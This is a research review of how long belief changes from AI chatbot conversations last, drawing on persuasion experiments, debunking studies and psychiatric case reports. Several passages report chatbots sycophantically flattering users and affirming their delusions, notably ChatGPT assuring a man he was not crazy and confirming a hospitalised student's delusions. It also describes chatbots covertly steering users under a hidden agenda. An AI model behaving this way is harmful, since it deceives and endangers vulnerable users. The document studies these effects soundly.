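# Do beliefs formed in long AI conversations persist after the AI is gone?

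## What does it mean for a belief to outlast its source?

Conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT can change what people believe. Researchers study how much of that change remains after the conversation ends, after the person loses or gives up the chatbot, or after the person learns that its claims were false. The evidence comes from several fields. Experimenters measure opinions before and after short chats with an AI and sometimes ask again weeks or months later. Psychologists study belief perseverance, which means continuing to hold a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Psychiatrists and journalists describe people who developed delusions in conversations with a chatbot. Work on people who left high-control groups, which regulate their members' information, relationships and daily life, offers an older comparison.

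One case shows why the question needs care. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows the 19 days after Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Brooks came to believe that he had founded a new mathematics in which numbers change over time, and that it could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. He had not finished high school, and he repeatedly asked the chatbot whether he was crazy. Each time it said no. He wrote to security agencies and cryptographers, but almost nobody answered. On May 24 he described the theory in neutral terms to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which said the chance that it was real was close to zero. He relayed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was fiction, and he broke with both the chatbot and the belief that day.

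### Removal, discrediting and refutation

Brooks stopped using the chatbot and recovered, but stopping probably mattered less than the other things that happened to him on May 24.

Suppose Brooks had lost access to the chatbot on May 20 because his subscription lapsed. This would have been removal, in which a person loses contact with the source but learns nothing new about its reliability. Brooks would have missed the daily encouragement, but every argument he trusted would have looked as good to him as it had the day before. Removal in itself gives no reason to change one's mind, much as a physics teacher's retirement gives her pupils no reason to doubt gravity. It may still change minds indirectly, since a person who no longer chats ten hours a day sleeps more, sees other people and forgets some of the arguments.

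A source is discredited when the person learns that it was unreliable or that its evidence was invented. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York who believed that ChatGPT was sentient and spent $900 on equipment to free it from OpenAI, the company that makes it. He was still convinced when he began reading a newspaper article about Brooks and, a few paragraphs in, recognized his own story. The article could not have examined James's project, but it showed him that ChatGPT had drawn a stranger into a similar experience. Discrediting a source removes a reason to believe its claim without giving a reason to disbelieve it, because an unreliable source can be right by luck. The person is left with whatever they would have thought without the source.

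Refutation gives a person evidence that the belief itself is false. Gemini's verdict on the new mathematics was a refutation, and it would have counted against the theory even if a distinguished mathematician had proposed it. Someone can accept a refutation and still trust the source about everything else.

Real episodes mix these events. Gemini told Brooks that the theory was almost certainly wrong and that ChatGPT was playing along with his narrative, which combined refutation and discrediting in one conversation. Even a decision to quit is seldom pure removal, because people rarely leave a source they still trust completely. Rolling Stone India's *ChatGPT Lured Him Down a Philosophical Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes J., a legal professional in California who gave up ChatGPT after a month and a half of building an all-embracing philosophy with it. He had already accused the chatbot of deceiving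 him before he quit. People who leave by choice therefore tell us little about what would happen to people whose access was cut off by someone else.

Some people who seem to have been separated from an AI are still using it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), a psychiatric case report, describes a Danish student who came to believe during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that would protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. His family brought him to a psychiatric emergency department, and doctors kept him on a closed ward. He continued writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it continued to confirm his ideas. The doctors learned of ChatGPT's role only months after his discharge.

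Most AI persuasion experiments with a follow-up test what happens when the source of a belief is removed. The chat ends, and researchers ask participants about the belief again later. The results do not automatically apply when a company announces that its model was wrong, or when a friend refutes the false claims one by one. Whether a person ought to drop a belief after losing its source is a separate, philosophical question.

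### Return, decay, residue and relapse

Beliefs also differ in how far they fade. If someone rates a claim at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 before a conversation and at 60 afterward, a rating of 50 a month later would be a full return to the earlier belief, and a rating of 53 would be partial decay. Residue means the beliefs, feelings or habits that remain after a person gives up a commitment, and a rating scale for the original claim can miss it entirely. Relapse means returning to a belief after abandoning it.

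The Danish student had no delusions three weeks after discharge. At three months he was back to his usual condition but fragile, with self-doubt and insecurity about what had happened, and at seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job. A questionnaire about the resistance movement would have shown a full return to his earlier beliefs at three weeks and missed the self-doubt. After a month away from the technology, J. was still intrigued by the ideas in the thousands of pages he had produced with ChatGPT, and he was reluctant even to glance at them for fear of being drawn back in. A moderator of the support group that Brooks helped found told Michigan Public that some people who have recently come out of these episodes still speak of their particular chatbot with reverence.

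*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear relapse in a 26-year-old woman. Her delusions went away completely under treatment, and she left hospital. She started using ChatGPT again, and about three months later, after another stretch of poor sleep, the delusions returned. In the meantime her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant and an antidepressant, so the chatbot is only one of several possible causes.

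These patterns are hard to tell apart with a single follow-up. If researchers ask only at the end, a person who goes from 60 to 50 and back to 60 looks the same as one who stayed at 60. Asking too early can also miss a later change. Futurism relays the account of Anthony Duncan, who spent four days on a psychiatric ward and didn't begin to see that the chatbot had affirmed his delusions until about a week after he left. Researchers who interviewed him on the day of discharge would have recorded no change.

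### How researchers measure what is left

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a design that is now fairly standard. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI arguing for the proposal, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI discussing a neutral, non-political topic. Participants rated the proposal again right after the chat, and five to ten months later the researchers invited them back to rate it again.

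Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so any later difference between them is due to the conversation or chance. Comparing each person's later answers with their rating from before the conversation reduces noise. The control group accounts for anything else that changes opinion over the months, such as a scandal or an election.

Retention is the share of an immediate effect on belief that researchers still measure at a later follow-up in the same people. In an invented example, two groups both start at an average of 50. Just after the conversation the treated people average 60 and the controls 50. A month later the treated people average 53 and the controls 50. Then

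retention = (53 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50) = 3/10 = 30%.

If a news story had meanwhile raised the control group's average to 52, the same treated average of 53 would mean only 10% retention, and a researcher without a control group would not have noticed the difference.

Retention can also exceed 100%. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, computed the ratio this way and got 1.02 after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the gap between the chatbot condition and a neutral chat grew from 0.107 just after the chat to 0.128 two weeks later. With about fifty participants, growth of that size could easily be chance. People's average movement in the chatbot's intended direction nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.158, but scores after the neutral chat rose too,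 from −0.020 to 0.030. Random error also distorts retention more when the immediate effect is small. An error of one point at follow-up shifts retention by 10 percentage points when the immediate effect was 10 points, and by 50 when it was 2.

The average also does not show how much of the belief change each person kept. Retention is 30% in all three of the invented groups below. Each group has 100 treated people and is compared with controls whose beliefs did not change.

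| What happened | Just after | A month later | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone kept a little | 100 people up 10 points | 100 people up 3 points | 10, then 3 |
| Some kept everything | 100 people up 10 points | 30 people up 10, 70 back at the start | 10, then 3 |
| Few moved, fewer stayed | 20 people up 50 points | 6 people up 50, the rest at the start | 10, then 3 |

The difference may hardly matter to a campaign manager counting votes, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried about harm, because the bottom row contains six people with a large and lasting change of mind. Researchers can look for such people by comparing the spread of individual changes among treated people with the spread among controls. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda in most conditions.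 The median change in belief was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that spread must come from the ordinary variation in people's answers when they use a slider twice, and the study mixed harmful steering with benign steering. Still, the spread could easily include a minority of large shifts. The study had no later follow-up, and Shen and colleagues say they cannot tell lasting revision from passing compliance.

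### Who comes back, and what they want to say

People do not drop out of follow-up surveys at random. In the middle row of the table, suppose all 30 people who kept the belief answer the survey, perhaps because the topic still interests them, but only 30 of the other 70 do. The average effect among those 60 is 5 points, so retention appears to be 50% instead of 30%. If people who kept an odd belief tended to avoid the researchers, retention would appear too low.

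Hackenburg and colleagues got follow-up answers from 2,782 of the 4,055 people in their three policy studies, or about 69%. They recalculated the immediate effect among those who returned, so that the retention ratio compared the same people at both times. They also checked that people who had talked to an AI came back as often as people who had talked to a human. Then they reweighted the results and calculated bounds on how much uneven dropout could have changed the comparison. Reweighting generally means counting some returners more heavily so that the sample again resembles the original one. The AI's lead over human persuaders remained after these checks. They are good checks on the comparison between groups but weaker ones on retention itself, because reweighting can correct only for recorded traits, and equal return rates do not show that people who dropped out kept as much of the effect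 as those who returned.

Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, which would probably make retention look too low. If 4 of the 10 points in the invented example were politeness that wore off within the month, the real immediate effect was 6 points, and the 3 that remained are 50% of it, not 30%. A wish to appear consistent would make retention look too high, since people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please is unlikely to explain an effect that is still present after months. That seems right for the part of the effect that lasted, but we still don't know how much of the part that faded was ever belief.

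The same difficulty arises in hospitals. The Danish student's doctors judged him free of psychosis when they discharged him on the fifth day. Three months later he said that he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out.

### Minutes in the laboratory, months at home

The policy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports earlier experiments led by the same researcher, the average was nine minutes. At his worst, Brooks spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT, over forty times the 14-minute median.

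The cases that cause most concern are delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a false belief grows and the chatbot affirms it. The term is not a diagnosis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases by the Human Line Project, the organization behind Brooks's support group. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports of harm, about half of them first-hand. Among the 64 reports that included how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. That figure may well include much harmless use before the trouble began, as it would for Brooks, who had used ChatGPT for years.

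The experiments also differ from these cases in where the ideas come from. Experimenters usually choose the claim and give the AI one short chance to argue for it, whereas Brooks and the Danish student brought their own ideas, diaries and hopes, and the chatbot built on them. The case reports also have no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have believed without a chatbot. Reported outcomes also vary with who wrote the report. Among the 185, recovery appears in 8 of the 95 first-hand accounts and in none of the 90 written by someone else, while ongoing symptoms appear in 6 of the first-hand accounts and 24 of the others. A person who is still deluded is unlikely to report the belief as a delusion, and a relative who is no longer worried may never write at all. Most of the reports mention neither recovery nor ongoing symptoms, so they can't be used to calculate a retention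 figure.

A few projects fall between these extremes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people through repeated AI sessions over four weeks, and *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, with persuasion measured at each session. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound an effect. It would be unethical to randomly assign people to have their delusions affirmed for a year, so the evidence on the longest and worst cases will probably remain observational.

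## How much of the change made by one AI conversation is left weeks or months later?

A month after a single conversation with an AI about politics, people still have roughly a third of the change in their opinion, and after most of a year, perhaps a seventh. People whom an AI talked out of a conspiracy theory or a popular myth seem to keep more of the change, although studies have followed them for two months at most.

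### Political opinions

The longest follow-up, by Hackenburg and colleagues in September 2026, covered ten British policy proposals. The median gap between conversation and follow-up was ten months in the first two studies and five months in the third. In the conversations that could be followed up, the AI had initially moved opinion 12.9 points further than a neutral chat. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained, or about 14%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

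The margins of error are wide for effects this small. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. For the human persuaders, it runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points. If they had kept 14% of their original effect, as the AI did, about one point would have remained, which is well within that interval. The AI's larger remaining effect may therefore only reflect its larger initial effect.

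Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the AI's effect faded faster than the debaters', though they had some reason to expect it. Opinions that people adopt without weighing the arguments carefully tend not to last, and the AI gave people little time to weigh anything. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up (publicly committed to it in advance), but they analyzed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the main experiments.

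Their fourth study measured behavior by having an AI or a professional canvasser encourage people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting difference between the two groups remains possible. The charity also kept the money from the first round, so a conversation can have a lasting result if someone donates or votes before the change in opinion fades.

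In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a political issue. A month later, 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first chat and 42% for the second.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change Americans' minds about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump shortly before the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 people talked for several minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her. Over a month later, the researchers surveyed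 84% of the participants again and estimated that slightly more than a third of the effect had persisted. A referee noted in the paper's published review file that the study had not measured real behavior such as turnout or donations.

Deep canvassing, a gentler style of persuasion, gave a similar figure. The persuader holds a long, emotionally engaging conversation that encourages people to take someone else's perspective. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, an AI did this with American adults, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. The immediate fall in prejudice was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale than in the control group. An earlier version of the study, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports a sample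 of 1,111 people and puts the remaining effects on prejudice and policy support at 30 to 40% of their initial size.

In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) measured opinions one, seven and eighteen weeks after a chatbot argued about legal markets for kidneys and about free trade. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and used utilitarian arguments (about consequences), deontological arguments (about duties), emotional arguments or narrative arguments (stories). All four kinds changed opinions at first, and most of the changes were still there after one week. After seven weeks only the narrative arguments had a detectable effect, but after eighteen weeks a change was still detectable across all the arguments together.

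The evidence that stories last longer than other arguments is weak, because dividing participants among four kinds of argument leaves fewer people in each group, and a real effect can easily go undetected in three of them. Sheen also found no sign that the type of argument changed how persuasive the chatbot was. The result at eighteen weeks is more informative because it uses data from all participants.

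### How Lin and colleagues arrived at "a third"

The figure of a third for the presidential election experiment is widely repeated, including by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in their *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. It comes from what Lin and colleagues call a persistence analysis, not from the retention ratio described in the previous section, which compares the groups that the researchers assigned.

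Lin and colleagues asked whether the people whose views moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. They looked at individuals because a lasting effect is hard to detect by comparing groups. If the immediate effect is about 3 points and a third of it remains, researchers have to detect a difference of about one point between two groups whose members vary enormously. Many participants didn't change their views during the conversation, so including them adds noise but no information about how long persuasion lasts.

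Each person gave three ratings: t0 before the conversation, t1 just after it and t2 at the follow-up. The researchers fitted the equation

t2 − t0 = a + b × (t1 − t0) + c × t0

to all the participants. The number b says how much additional change at the follow-up goes with each additional point of immediate change, among people who started at the same rating. If people kept everything, b would be 1. If the immediate change told us nothing about the later one, b would be 0. For candidate preference b was 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. When the researchers assumed that everyone who had dropped out had gone back to their original view, it fell to 0.25.

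In computer simulations, this method detected persistence under 85% of the conditions that Lin and colleagues tried, while comparing the assigned groups detected it under only 41%. However, the experiment randomized which chatbot each person talked to, not how far each person's rating moved. Anything that affects a person's second and third ratings without affecting the first will therefore raise b, even if the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that such influences are unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings.

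Answers given eight minutes apart can still differ by accident, however. Imagine a study in which nobody's opinion ever changes. One woman's settled view is 50, but she accidentally sets the slider to 46 the first time, then to 50 both later times. She appears to have risen 4 points during the conversation and kept the whole gain a month later. A man who answers 54 and then 50 twice appears to have made a lasting move in the other direction. Across many such people, early and late changes are correlated even though nobody has changed their mind.

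If the conversation persuades no one and the errors in the three ratings are independent, b, the estimate of persistence, is still exactly one half when the equation leaves out the starting rating. Including the starting rating lowers b only slightly, to about 0.47 if random error makes up a tenth of the variation in people's ratings. If the conversation does persuade people, b is a weighted average of the true persistence and this spurious value. The simulations could not reveal the problem because every immediate change in them was a real effect of the conversation.

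Comparing the assigned groups avoids this weakness, since random errors affect both groups equally. For candidate preference, this comparison put the remaining effect at 26% of the original, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Such estimates are unstable, as the data on voting intentions show. Just after the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot had raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 3.06 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump chatbot. At the follow-up the difference was 2.97 points, which would be retention of 97%. The pro-Trump chatbot had raised intentions to vote for Trump by 2.22 points, of which 0.04 points, or 2%, remained. The persistence analysis nevertheless gave a higher figure for Trump (0.63) than for Harris (0.50).

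It is still a reasonable guess that a third of the immediate effect of political persuasion remains after a month. The Levers study is the better evidence for this because its immediate effects were larger and were defined by comparison with a control group.

### Conspiracy theories and popular myths

Before most of these results appeared, a study of conspiracy theories led people to expect much more durable effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of messages lasting 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the AI about something else.

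In the first of the two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. The treated participants all started above the midpoint of the scale. Their confidence in their theory dropped by about a fifth, and over a quarter ended up below the midpoint. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change from the ratings just after the conversation. When they assumed that the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had fully returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points, about three quarters of the initial one.

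A later experiment on myths about psychology found more fading. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, had 375 people rate their belief in 16 misconceptions, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. They then assigned each person to discuss their most strongly held misconception with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage about it, or chat with the AI about a neutral topic. Immediately afterward, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower among people who had discussed it with the AI than among those who had chatted about a neutral topic. The gap shrank to 29.1 points after ten days and 20.0 points after two months, or about 80% and 55% of its initial size.

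Comparison with the neutral group changes that last figure a lot. Among people who completed every survey, average belief in those who had discussed their misconception with the AI fell from 91.2 before the conversation to 52.3 just after it, then rose to 57.1 two months later. Without the comparison, they appear to have kept 88% of the change. But belief in the neutral group also fell, from 89.1 to 75.4, although nobody had corrected them. Part of the reason is probably regression to the mean. The researchers had picked the highest of each person's 16 ratings, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower when people rate the same claim again. Some people may also have become curious and looked the claim up.

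In Corbett and Tangen's study, the AI's advantage over the textbook passage hardly shrank. It was 9.8 points at the start, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months. They conclude that the two converged because the difference was no longer statistically significant after two months, but their numbers do not really show convergence. The two-month estimate has a confidence interval from about −1 to 17 points. The textbook readers had kept about 44% of their own initial gain over the neutral group.

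In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on conspiracy theories about news that was only days old. They ran one experiment with 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy. Discussing their theory with an AI lowered their belief in it by about 7 points in each experiment, compared with a chat about an irrelevant topic.

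The follow-ups asked about other events rather than those theories again, so they can't be used to calculate retention. They tested whether skepticism about one conspiracy carries over to the next, and the results conflict. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police charged a man who had been hiding with a gun on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about the second incident, and about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

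The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered. It asked 872 returning believers about an attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan that had happened in the meantime. The debunking conversation lowered conspiracy beliefs about the attack by only 0.5 points (confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). It lowered belief in popular conspiracy theories in general by 3.3 points, but that effect shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

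The researchers also ran a persistence analysis on the Kirk data. It suggested that 12% of a person's immediate change in belief about the Kirk killing carried over to their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% to their belief in other popular theories. They call these results merely suggestive. The figures pool all participants, including people in the control groups who had shifted their answers without any debunking, and the rate of carry-over did not differ significantly between the groups. That could mean that all changes of mind last equally well, but we would also expect it if much of the measured carry-over came from random error.

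### The follow-ups side by side

The table gives retention as a comparison with a control group wherever the researchers made one.

| Time since the conversation | Study | What the persuader tried to change | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Corbett and Tangen | Strongest psychology myth | 80% |
| 1 month | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Opinions on British political issues | 36–42% |
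| Over 1 month | Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | 26% by comparing groups, 34% by persistence analysis |
| 5 weeks | *Deep canvassing using AI* | Attitudes toward immigrants and immigration policy | 30–40% |
| 2 months | Costello and colleagues (2024) | The person's own conspiracy theory | No significant loss; about 76% if all dropouts reverted |
| 2 months | Corbett and Tangen | Strongest psychology myth | 55% |
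| 5–10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Opinions on British policy proposals | 14% |
| 5–10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, humans | The same proposals | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, as the Levers study might suggest, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. Those were different experiments with different issues and AI models, but Corbett and Tangen's participants showed the same pattern. They lost a fifth of the effect in ten days. At that rate, only about a quarter would have remained after two months, but more than half did. This may be because some people return to their old view within days while others change their minds for good, though the averages alone are not enough to confirm it.

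### Human persuaders and political advertising

Hackenburg and colleagues' human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, champion debaters and 19 professional canvassers. Together they had almost no measurable effect after five to ten months. This looks surprising, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which professional canvassers changed political attitudes durably. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) also describes the attitude change from deep canvassing as unusually durable.

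The two results are compatible. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' study typed messages to strangers about policy proposals they had received a week earlier, and could not use their voices or faces. The follow-up also came five months later, and the researchers pooled the canvassers' results with those of other persuaders, so we can learn little from it about canvassers in particular. We would learn more from an experiment in which the same canvassers talked to some people at their doors and others by online chat.

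When an AI does the deep canvassing, the effect doesn't clearly last longer than that of other strategies. The 30 to 40% left after five weeks is about what the Levers study found after a month, and most of the AIs in that study used other strategies. Perhaps canvassing's lasting effect depends on meeting a person. It could also depend on the topic, since attitudes toward a group of people may not fade at the same rate as opinions about a tax.

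The available comparison with political advertising covers only the size of the effect, not how quickly it fades. Vargiu and Nai estimate that advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The AI conversations about Harris and Trump moved candidate support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. If a third of that lasts for a month, the remaining effect is of roughly the same order as an advertisement's initial effect, though a point on a support scale is not the same as a percentage point of votes. A campaign could also show someone an advertisement again much more easily than it could persuade them to have another conversation.

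### Why debunking might last longer than political persuasion

After one or two months, between half and all of the effect remained in the debunking experiments, compared with about a third in the political experiments. The difference might come from the facts in the conversation, the kind of belief, what people heard afterward or how researchers measured the change.

Facts matter to the immediate effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues repeated their conversations about conspiracy theories, removing one possible cause of the effect at a time. In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. When told to persuade without evidence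 or reasoned argument, the AI turned to analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

In a second experiment, with 903 participants, a single message tailored to the person's own theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so a back-and-forth exchange is not essential. It also could not explain the difference in durability, because the political experiments used conversations too.

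Neither experiment measured beliefs again later, so they show what makes debunking strong but not what makes it last. The political studies suggest that factual content is not enough to make a change last. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to rely on information, and the AIs in their first two studies made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, yet most of the effect was gone within months. Sheen found that people who vividly remembered the conversation with the chatbot had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If lasting change depended on remembering the facts, accurate memory should have helped.

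The kind of belief is a more promising explanation. A conspiracy theory makes a claim about what happened, and it often rests on a few pieces of evidence. For instance, one of the AI's messages explained that the American flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Someone who believed the landing was staged because the flag seemed to wave loses that reason, and may never find another, even after forgetting about the rod. An opinion about a policy usually depends on many considerations, some for and some against. A new fact adds one more, and as the person forgets it, their opinion returns to what it was.

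This explanation predicts that corrections of simple factual errors should last very well. Corbett and Tangen's participants held errors of this kind, yet nearly half of the effect was gone after two months. So the distinction between facts and opinions can explain at most part of the pattern. It does not explain why doubts about conspiracy theories lasted while people drifted back toward believing that we use only 10% of our brains.

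What people heard afterwards could explain that. Someone who has just changed their mind about an old conspiracy theory may not hear it mentioned for months, whereas myths about the brain turn up in advertisements and casual conversation. The participants who talked about Harris and Trump returned to a presidential campaign in which both sides were trying to win them over every day. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments randomly varied what people heard between the conversation and the follow-up. The Kirk experiment came close to a natural test, since theories about the killing were spreading widely at the time, but the researchers didn't ask about the same theories a month later. We therefore don't know whether debunking lasts when people hear many opposing claims.

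The way belief is measured could also produce an apparent difference where there is none. In the debunking experiments, participants wrote out their own theory and then rated an AI-generated summary of it. They might lower their rating because one detail in the summary was wrong while still believing in the conspiracy. *Just the Facts* checked for this. When the summary left out the person's specific evidence, belief fell by 13.3 points, which is no smaller than the usual drop. When people rated their belief before elaborating on their evidence, it fell by 10.3 points. These checks, which concern only the immediate effect, give no reason to think that the original result was an artifact. But they could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so a smaller distortion could have gone unnoticed.

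Timing also explains some of the contrast. Most of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants answered after about ten months, much longer than any of the debunking studies waited. The fair comparison is at one or two months, where the claim that the effect of debunking hardly fades rests mainly on one experiment from 2024.

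## Do longer or repeated exchanges with AI leave more lasting beliefs?

Longer and repeated exchanges may well leave more lasting beliefs, but no published trial appears to test this directly. A direct test would have people talk with a chatbot for weeks, end the conversations, and ask them much later what they still believed. Some researchers have run conversations for weeks without checking ordinary beliefs afterward, while others have taken an AI away but checked only minutes later.

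### What more time could add

Conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* lasted seven turns on average. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening encounters far more claims, often the same ones repeatedly. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to the research review in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, repeated claims seem more accurate because they are easier to process. Knowing the subject well does not reliably protect people from this effect. A chatbot that returned to one idea every day might therefore strengthen a belief without offering any new argument.

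Repeated agreement from a chatbot can also make someone increasingly confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as selectively confirming evidence does, making them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. For example, a man might give his theory of prime numbers a 10% chance of being right and think a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a correct theory as a wrong one. One compliment should then raise his estimate to 18%. Five compliments, if he counts each as separate evidence, raise it to 78%. But if the chatbot would have praised any theory, he should have stayed at 10%. A belief supported by many such exchanges might also fade more slowly, because he could forget one and still remember the others.

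Over weeks, a user may come to trust the chatbot and tell it personal details, which it can then use in its arguments. Users may also hold more firmly to conclusions they have put into their own words.

There is some evidence of diminishing returns. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance less often as a conversation went on, and only occasionally after turn 21. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no trend in the chatbot's effect on people's decisions over ten consecutive tasks. But neither result shows how long beliefs last. More conversation might not change a belief any further but could still make it harder to forget.

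### Four weeks of conversations

*Talk2AI* has some of the most suitable data for tracking opinions across several conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four ten-turn conversations, a week apart, about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large, and kept the model and topic the same for all four conversations. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and never let them change the subject.

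After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. There appears to be no published analysis of how these ratings changed over the four weeks, and even a good one would be limited by the data. Someone who reports a change of 50 out of 100 every week could be moving steadily in one direction or going back and forth. The dataset paper describes no comparison group that skipped the conversations and no follow-up after the last one. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and they may have been more open than most people to an AI's arguments or more inclined to dispute them.

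*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* tested people without the AI, but it measured a skill rather than a belief. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The analysis included 67 of the 105 recruits. Talking to the AI raised their accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone, they were 15.3 points less accurate at week 4 than at week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from the fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks.

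The AI's help may have eroded people's own ability to spot fakes, as the researchers conclude, and people did agree with the AI more often by the end. But the paper describes no group that judged the same items over the four weeks without an AI. The researchers also divided their 49 items among the three sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot. That would explain a decline confined to fake items just as well as growing dependence on the AI would.

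Participants in the later sessions also rejudged two items from the session before. Their answers could have shown whether a corrected belief lasted two weeks, but the analysis excludes items that people had already seen. In an exploratory analysis, when the AI asked guiding questions about fake items, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (correlation −0.18) but better alone afterward (0.29). This fits the idea that people keep what they work out for themselves, but the researchers compared many conversational strategies, so one or two correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

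### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

The clearest test of what happens after the AI is removed is *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants judged whether tissue samples, shown as grids of dark and light cells, indicated an invented disease. A majority of dark cells meant disease for half the participants and health for the other half. After everyone practiced their rule, a supposed AI labeled the samples positive or negative. It labeled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

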